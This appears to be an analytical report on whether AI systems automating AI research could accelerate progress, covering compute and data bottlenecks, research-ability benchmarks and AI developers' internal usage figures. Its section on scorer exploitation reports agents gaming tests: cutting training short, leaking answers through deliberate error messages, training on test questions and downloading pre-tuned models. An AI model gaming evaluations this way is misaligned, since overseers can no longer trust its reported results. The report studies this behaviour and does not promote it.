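They then tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, an experiment close to their size needs more compute, so this version divides research compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

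The two versions lead to opposite interpretations of the same spending. Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, so a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Suppose also that wages hardly change and the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. In the first version, the company is buying more units of compute, which have become cheaper, as one would expect if compute and staff are substitutes. In the second, it is spending more on full-size experiments even though they have become more expensive, because staff can't replace them.

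The estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero when the size of training runs was added to the equation, which supports the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, this addition should not have changed the estimate.

The data are too weak to settle the matter, though. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. An incorrect ratio would be harmless if the true ratio were constant, but it may have changed a lot. The assumption also fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance and puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's close fit is weak evidence. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results as similar. With equal weights, 0.89 would still put the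 ceiling at roughly 300 times.

Work published in September 2026 still relies on these two numbers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. To decide between the versions, researchers would have to find out whether results from small experiments hold at full scale. Ho and Whitfill propose two tests. One would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. The other would check whether methods that work in small runs still work in large ones. If teams with small budgets found nearly as many improvements that held at full scale, the first version would be closer to the truth. If the budget needed for a useful result grew in step with the largest models, the second would be. Few organisations other than the AI developers could afford the full-scale test.

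### Better, smaller and cheaper experiments

Those who doubt that compute would hold back the acceleration say that abundant AI labour would get more research out of each chip. Agents could design experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early, learn from smaller runs and write more efficient algorithms.

More efficient algorithms don't necessarily let a company run more experiments on its largest models. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for research and its largest model takes 50 units to train, so it can run two full-size experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability, it can run four experiments on models as good as the old one. But if it uses the gain to train a better model with the same 50 units, it can still run only two full-size experiments. Efficiency removes this limit only if lessons from models of a fixed capability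 keep applying to stronger ones.

Smaller experiments raise the ceiling by more. If a run a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, the company can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, even a large one-time gain like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so the experiments needed would have to keep getting smaller as AI labour grows.

Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, but some improvements only show up at scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining algorithms multiplied efficiency by 2.5 each year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5 at small scale. A company that relied on small runs could discard a method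 that would have worked in a large one.

The gains from choosing better experiments are also limited. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect selection would produce ten times as many improvements from the same compute. Any further gain would require larger improvements.

Forethought's best argument is that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even as the number of full-size experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the measured improvement may have depended on the growth in training compute.

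These replies therefore may raise the limit a long way, but they don't remove it. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which with equal weights puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. These estimates are based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurement. The note gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite compute bottlenecks.

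The elasticity may also change over time. In a reply to comments on the estimates, Whitfill agreed that if it fell below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* proposes an alternative to the elasticity formula, but says its most important unknown can't yet be measured and has no historical analogue.

### The length of training runs

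Some work takes time no matter how many researchers a company has. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can last three months or more, which allows at most four generations a year if a company trains each model from scratch, one after another.

Companies can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, as Eth and Davidson suggest. They can also keep improving a model after pretraining, with further reinforcement learning or better tools, and use each improved version in research immediately, without waiting for a new pretraining run. Nobody knows how far this can go.

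Researchers also have to make some discoveries in sequence, because they use the results of one experiment to choose the next. The growth equation leaves this out. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of the software limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can add. The acceleration would then build more gradually, but Trammell's equation is even harder to estimate from data.

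Training compute can also limit how much better algorithms help. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this, but any dependence means that a leap in algorithms has its full effect only after the chips arrive.

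### Data

A shortage of data could hold the acceleration back, because adding researchers doesn't increase the supply of human writing. Chan and colleagues say that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress, and that people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this limit through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Much of AI research also gives fast, measurable feedback, so data may hold back the core loop less than it holds back other uses of AI. In biology, where feedback may come from laboratory experiments, AI would have to wait longer for noisier results.

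How serious the data limit is depends on where past progress came from. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that most of what counts as algorithmic progress has come from better data, such as better-filtered web text and better training tasks. Companies can probably make the gain from filtering only once. Training tasks are more promising, because AI can help write them. According to another analysis, most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, in which case data would not be a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill suggest controlled experiments that vary the data and the algorithm separately, since published papers usually change both.

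### Ideas getting harder to find

The growth equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but some parts of AI development also have a known limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip.

If *r* is above 1, the growth of an automated workforce more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which puts the exponents of the growth equation at λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. The calculation assumes full automation and ignores limits on compute and data.

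Including compute reverses the result. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI developers' research spending. So even at an elasticity of exactly 1, where there is no ceiling, 1% more labour adds only a third of a percent to research effort. This divides λ by three, to 0.47, so each doubling takes 1.46 times as long as the last. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 6.6 and the third 9.6.

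The same cut lowers the central estimates of *r* for the three areas from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Language models are the only area whose 90% range still reaches the threshold of 1, with an upper end of 1.07. The cut would not apply if experiments on models of a fixed capability were enough, because better software would then increase the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers.

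## How much AI research can AI systems do today?

AI systems already beat experts at some parts of AI research and fail at others, depending largely on whether a program can score the result. A program can measure how long it takes to train a small model to a set accuracy, but it can't score a decision about which line of research to pursue for the next year. Most published experiments use tasks that a program can score, because these are easier to run and compare, so together the experiments overstate how much of AI research AI systems can do.

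### Propose, test, keep

Most scored results come from the same simple cycle that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe AlphaEvolve as a search through program code, with a language model making the changes. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. People supply a working program and an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and returns a score.
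2. The system shows a language model some of the best candidates so far.
3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. The system keeps good versions and returns to step 2.

The model doesn't have to know in advance which changes will work, because a failed test takes little time. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the blogger bhavsarpratik, gives figures for autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs the same cycle on code for training a tiny language model. Roughly 700 attempts produced 20 changes worth keeping, which cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2 by 11%. Each test takes five minutes, so 700 tests take about 58 hours on one machine, compared with more than 13 years if each test took a week.

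Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that faster code for one calculation had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Both savings are worth a lot of money at Google's size, but they are small compared with the field's normal progress. If software efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, ordinary progress adds another 1% every three or four days. A system like AlphaEvolve would have to find such savings very often, or find much larger ones, to change that pace by itself.

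### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

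The model isn't 13 times as good as the researcher, who could make the code more than 4 times faster with more time. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and code that one person can make 4 times faster in a working day has a lot of waste in it.

OpenAI uses a related test. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two new models, Astra and Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the description of the test, in which the model has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a specified level of prediction accuracy. Another blogger, therandomarchivist, reports in *2027* that Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%. These second-hand figures correspond to training speeds of 1.75 and 1.17 times the baseline. Comparing Astra's 1.75 with Anthropic's 52 doesn't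 show which model is the better engineer, because the two tests start from different code.

METR gave its agents a much harder starting point, the 78th record in the NanoGPT speedrun, from March 2026. Volunteers in this public contest in fast training had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run for computing and model use. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

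METR also compared costs, using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. To estimate human effort, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while the whole contest had taken an estimated $250,000 of human effort. These agents were a cheap way to get the next 1% but could not have replaced the contributors. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change that conclusion.

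The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 and described most of the rest as parameter tweaking.

Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a separate track of the contest. This track allows changes only to the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its weights. GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% in 8.7 days, about half of it on the first day. So at least one model kept finding improvements for a week, whereas METR's older agents soon stopped. Prime Intellect adds that agents are very good at trying out settings and combining known methods, but that they struggle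 to come up with new ideas and need new human records to keep improving.

Specialists have worked on AI developers' training code for years, so it probably resembles the late stages of the contest more than Anthropic's starting code. The METR result is therefore more relevant, and it suggests that an agent working alone would improve such code by a few percent, not fiftyfold. Nobody has published the same test with the models of autumn 2026.

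### Training a whole model

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a much broader job than speeding up code. Each had to turn a model that had only been through pretraining into a useful assistant. All ten started from the same NVIDIA model, with about 30 billion weights. Each had six days, 1,000 hours of chip time and $300 for its own model calls, and had to choose the data, write the training code and pick the final version. The instructions named no target benchmark.

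NVIDIA had already made its own assistant from the same starting model, which gave the experiment a reference. Progress on a benchmark is

100 × (agent's model − starting model) ÷ (NVIDIA's assistant − starting model)

If the starting model scores 20, NVIDIA's assistant 60 and the agent's model 50, the agent has closed 75% of the gap. All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best one, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons, people rated NVIDIA's assistant slightly higher, at 1,182 points to 1,161. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes. After statistical adjustment for answer length and formatting, the two were level.

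The agents used familiar methods. All of them trained their models on public collections of example instructions and answers, and six then added training on preferences between answers. The amount of computing they used made little difference, because they lacked good ideas for how to use it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 hours of chip time, and people preferred the model it trained to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 hours of chip time.

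In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the adjusted gap to NVIDIA's assistant, but the median gain on benchmarks was only 2 percentage points of progress. This is a cycle of improvement from user feedback, but the agents were improving other models, which use about 3 billion weights at a time and are far weaker than the agents themselves.

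Shi and colleagues, who work at Amazon, ran a longer loop on another NVIDIA model of the same size. In each round, seven agents tried different changes to the data and training, while an eighth kept the standard setup to show how much scores vary by chance. Another agent then summarised the results, and a planning agent rewrote the search plan for the next round. After four rounds over several weeks, the model scored 0.86 in an NVIDIA contest on logic puzzles. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked 8th of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. An earlier design, in which specialised agents passed work to one another like a human team, had failed because errors built up with each hand-over.

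People had written and checked the entire starting setup, so the agents never had to build a training system. The planning agent also looked at the contest's public leaderboard between rounds, so the final score there is not a fully independent test. The same system has trained models of 120 and 550 billion weights end to end, but there is no human result to compare those runs with, so they show only that the loop works at that size.

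An assistant has to be good at many things at once, which is harder than doing well at one. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had agents choose training data over five rounds, then tested the trained models on separate benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, one small model gained 6.9 points in medicine and 3.7 in code but lost 2.8 in mathematics and 2.7 in science. Another gained 2.8 in medicine but lost 1.2 in code.

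OpenAI has used an agent for this kind of work on a real product. According to The Decoder, a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a loosely worded prompt to post-train Luna, a smaller model. Sol had to find the right training configurations, pick suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything ran correctly. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on this. Judging by the prompt, though, the script already existed, so Sol was mostly following a set procedure.

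### How agents exploit the scorer

An agent working toward a score may find ways to raise it without doing the task. METR's agents repeatedly tried to cheat in the NanoGPT contest, for example by shutting off parts of the training just before the finish. This produced a good time in the test but would have been useless in practice.

bhavsarpratik recounts a more elaborate case from the Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which agents build other agents. One agent couldn't solve a task honestly, so it wrote a solver that failed on purpose in such a way that the error messages contained the correct answers. It then read the messages and submitted the answers. In PostTrainBench, where agents train small models, some trained on the test questions, and others skipped the training and downloaded a model that someone else had already tuned.

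Scores can also mislead when nobody cheats. In the Amazon experiment, some agents raised the internal score to a record 0.93 to 0.94, mostly by fixing the category of puzzle that looked weakest, but the contest score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The planning agent noticed this and began to ask for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the contest score. Shi and colleagues regard this as evidence of discovery, not just optimisation. It is impressive, but the agent could discover the problem only because it had the contest score to compare with, and a company training its most advanced model has no equivalent.

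Human votes don't solve this problem, because people like long answers. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agent whose rating improved most in the second stage, had raised the median length of its model's answers from 61 to 508 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). The ratings adjust for length, so some of the gain is probably real, but how much depends on the adjustment.

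Anything the score leaves out can get worse while the score improves. The instructions in *RSI Arena* did not mention safety. After the second stage, the model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash had trained scored 24.5 on a test of harmful help, up from 2.6.

### What time horizons measure

The most widely quoted measure of AI's abilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

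Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person one hour, half of those that take eight hours and 15% of those that take a week. Its 50% time horizon is eight hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works, so the model may need only twenty minutes for an eight-hour task. One also can't rely on the model for a day's work, since it fails half of the eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is much shorter.

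Claude models' time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic says that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which it called "at the upper end" of what it can measure without new tasks.

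The reason is that the method relies on models failing some tasks. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% lies beyond the data. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of long tasks, where one more success or failure can change it a lot. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because a skilled person has to do each one first. METR would have to pay for a month of expert work to time a single person on a month-long task.

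Even a reliable horizon of several weeks would not mean that AI could run a research project of that length, because most of METR's tasks have a clear goal and a clear way to measure success. METR lists 16 features that make a task messy, and the tasks in the first version of its suite have an average of about 3.7.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research taste seemed like it might be the last part of research that only people can do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one component of it by testing how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them once someone has chosen the problem.

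Jaffe and Sherburn separated this skill from coding by using two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Researcher can use 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a common AI chip, within 120 hours of real time. The eight tasks cover topics such as choosing pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them.

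They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder and budget but designing experiments without AI help. The best human attempt at each task serves as the baseline.

The main result is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

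The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But *TasteVal* also compares the quality of the final result alone, regardless of how much computing it took. On this second measure, the models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

The two rates can differ this much because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the last 10%. A model that ends at 90% after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.5, because the expert got there in half the time. A model that matches the expert's final score at 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only 11% higher, but its multiplier is twice as high. As models approach the expert's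 level, small gains in quality therefore produce large gains in the multiplier.

The more relevant rate depends on what an AI developer is short of. If it is short of chips for experiments, the faster rate is more relevant, because it describes the saving when a model reaches known results with less computing, which frees chips for other work. But a company trying to build the world's best model needs results that nobody has reached yet, and the slower rate seems the better guide to those. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trends than in any single model's figure, because results differ so much between tasks. All the work ran on one chip, one experiment at a time, whereas AI developers run many large experiments in parallel.

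AI models can beat experts on tasks of this size without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. The models with the higher multipliers mostly combined published methods, and so did the experts. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined several, 8% changed the structure of a known component, and none was truly new. The test therefore can't show that people are more inventive than AI.

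Models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Models are getting better at predicting results, and a researcher can skip an experiment if its outcome is predictable. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

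Extra thinking may also save computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there could be no true effect.

An AI auditor checked every submission for cheating and flagged none of the newest models' final submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed each flagged case by hand, but a cheat subtle enough to fool the auditor would have stayed in the results. They attribute the low rate of cheating partly to careful prompts and task design, so it doesn't contradict the cheating found in other benchmarks.

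### Research without a score

*TasteVal* also comes closest to directly measuring how much a score helps. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function and its accompanying data. The models knew that a hidden score existed but had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Losing the score roughly halved the multiplier, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts who set the baseline had the score.

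Real open-ended research is even harder because it may have no hidden score. The Anthropic project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one is an intermediate case, because the agents chose their own experiments but had a clear number to improve.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement in the middle of a project. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then decided whose choice was better. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The increase is informative, but the percentages don't show whether Claude usually chooses better than researchers do, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the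 person had chosen badly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. So agents still failed at about two-thirds of the longer tasks, even though METR's time horizons for the best models had passed 16 hours months earlier. METR tests agents on different tasks, and a company's internal systems hold many details that an agent can't know from its training.

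The rates also differed by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Agents failed most of this last group even though code can be tested automatically, so their success depends on more than whether the work can be scored clearly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues examined complete research projects through two case studies. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the judges were assessing rival answers to their own questions. Owen, writing for Epoch AI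 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), reaches a similar verdict using a separate test, InnovationEval, and sums up its early evidence as "No".

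## How much of the work inside AI companies is done by AI?

Tests such as these show what AI systems can do with tasks that researchers set them. Nearly all the evidence on how much of a developer's everyday work they do comes from the companies themselves, and each company counts something different:

| Company | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New code that AI generated | 25% (October 2024) | 75% (April 2026) |
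| Anthropic | Merged lines of code attributed to Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Lines merged per engineer per day | Baseline (2024) | 8 times the baseline (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agent running time per human workday | Under 1 workday (before June 2026) | 3.1 workdays (mid-August 2026) |

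### Lines of code, running time and who leads

The two code shares aren't strictly comparable, because Google's covers new code and Anthropic's covers lines merged into the production codebase. Anthropic says its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's figure for merged code is conservative, because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. A share of 80% can't rise much further, but the amount of code keeps growing. In a July 2026 METR note analysing the figures, Thomas Kwa reports that output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

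OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or nearly 25 hours, for every day a person worked. Three agents running throughout each researcher's workday would produce about that figure, even if their work was useless. An agent that fails for ten hours also adds more to the total than one that solves a problem in ten minutes.

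On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate. People stepped in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, so this is still AI-assisted research. But the AI does seem to be taking over work that colleagues used to do for each other. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

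Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closest to measuring who does the research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal records. It placed 26% of the work at AL4 and none at AL5, and found that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%.

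Part of the jump from under 1% to 26% may come from the scale itself. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them all up to AL4 at once. The ratings are also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

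AI's share of the work can also grow because AI adds new work. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. If a team runs its usual ten projects and adds four that Claude leads, Claude leads 29% of the team's projects, but the original ten are no further along.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

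The eightfold gain in lines of code shrinks at each step between writing code and producing research. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. If Claude needs 1.5 times as many lines as a person, eight times the lines do about 5.3 times as much work.

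Some of that code has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching long-running agents and code that redid all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If half of the code is like this and worth almost nothing, the 5.3 figure falls to 2.7.

Coding is also only part of the job, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. If half the job still takes as long as before, 2.7 times as much useful code leads to less than 2.7 times as much research, and how much less depends on how much extra code helps when the rest of the work hasn't increased.

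### Kwa's models

Kwa takes the eightfold figure at face value and works out the researcher uplift it implies. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old, that AI speeds up nothing except coding, and that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. His simplest model is

*Y* = *C*^β · *O*^(1−β)

where *Y* is research output, *C* is code, *O* is everything else and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If code output grows by a factor of *M* and nothing else changes, uplift is *M*^β. Kwa sets β at one half, which gives √8, or 2.83.

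This is more than faster coding alone would allow if researchers kept doing coding and other work in the same proportions. In a project that is half coding, even instant coding would then only double the speed, and code output could at most double too. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its engineers must be producing far more code for each hour of other work. Kwa infers that the extra code is worth having, since otherwise the engineers would spend the time on something else.

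He then varies σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between code and other work. If *g* is how many times more code a person produces in an hour, uplift *U* and code output *M* are

*U* = [β · *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

With σ at 2 and β at one half, these simplify to *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* = *g*²/*U*. A *g* of 4.8 then gives an uplift of 2.9 and about 8 times the code. Kwa solves for *g* at other values of σ in the same way:

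| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift barely changes because the usefulness of extra code and the speed-up needed to produce it offset each other. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, people spend less time coding, so coding must have become enormously faster to yield eight times as much. A smaller speed-up is enough if extra code is very useful, because people then spend nearly all their time on it. The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck, as it happens only when code output has grown by a factor close to *e*², or 7.4.

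The result depends much more on β, the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets it at one half but says he is unsure of it. His simplest model gives an uplift of 2 if the share was a third and 4.3 if it was 70%.

In another version, AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code, and uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, but it would be higher if AI also helped outside coding. For example, a 1.3-fold speed-up of everything else would raise the 2.83 estimate to 3.2. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

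### The disagreement at METR

Kwa accepts that wordy code alone could bring his estimate down to 2. His rough central estimate from the trial is that code written with AI has 1.83 times as many lines, which would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But he doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so the increase from 2.5 to 8 should be mostly real.

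His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. The factors of 1.5 for wordiness and 2 for nearly worthless code in the example above are Rush's guesses, and they give an uplift of about 1.6 in Kwa's simplest model. Rush also questions averaging over everyone who merged code in the past twelve months, since not all of them do research.

They disagree mainly about whether the way researchers spend their time shows what the code is worth. Kwa's models assume it does, although he concedes that people may write more code because it has become fun. An engineer who enjoys directing agents can produce a lot of code that adds little to research, and a line count includes that code along with the useful code. The eightfold figure could therefore correspond to an uplift above or below 2.

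### What staff report

The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Respondents compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, users of its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

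METR collected the 12-fold figure from informal Slack polls during a review of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much.

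In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already argued against taking the 4x literally. In the strict sense, it means Anthropic would do as well as it does with AI if it had no AI but every employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. In a weaker sense, it means last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The weaker claim can be true while the strict one is false, because people choose different work when AI makes it quicker to do.

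For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude didn't save the company four years of labour. The March poll partly avoids this problem because its question was about projects people would have worked on anyway, though they could still have added extra tasks within those projects.

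Greenblatt's own guess for the strict sense was about 1.55, with low confidence, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees were closer to 1.5 than to 4. He may have been too cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR later put Anthropic's at about 2.

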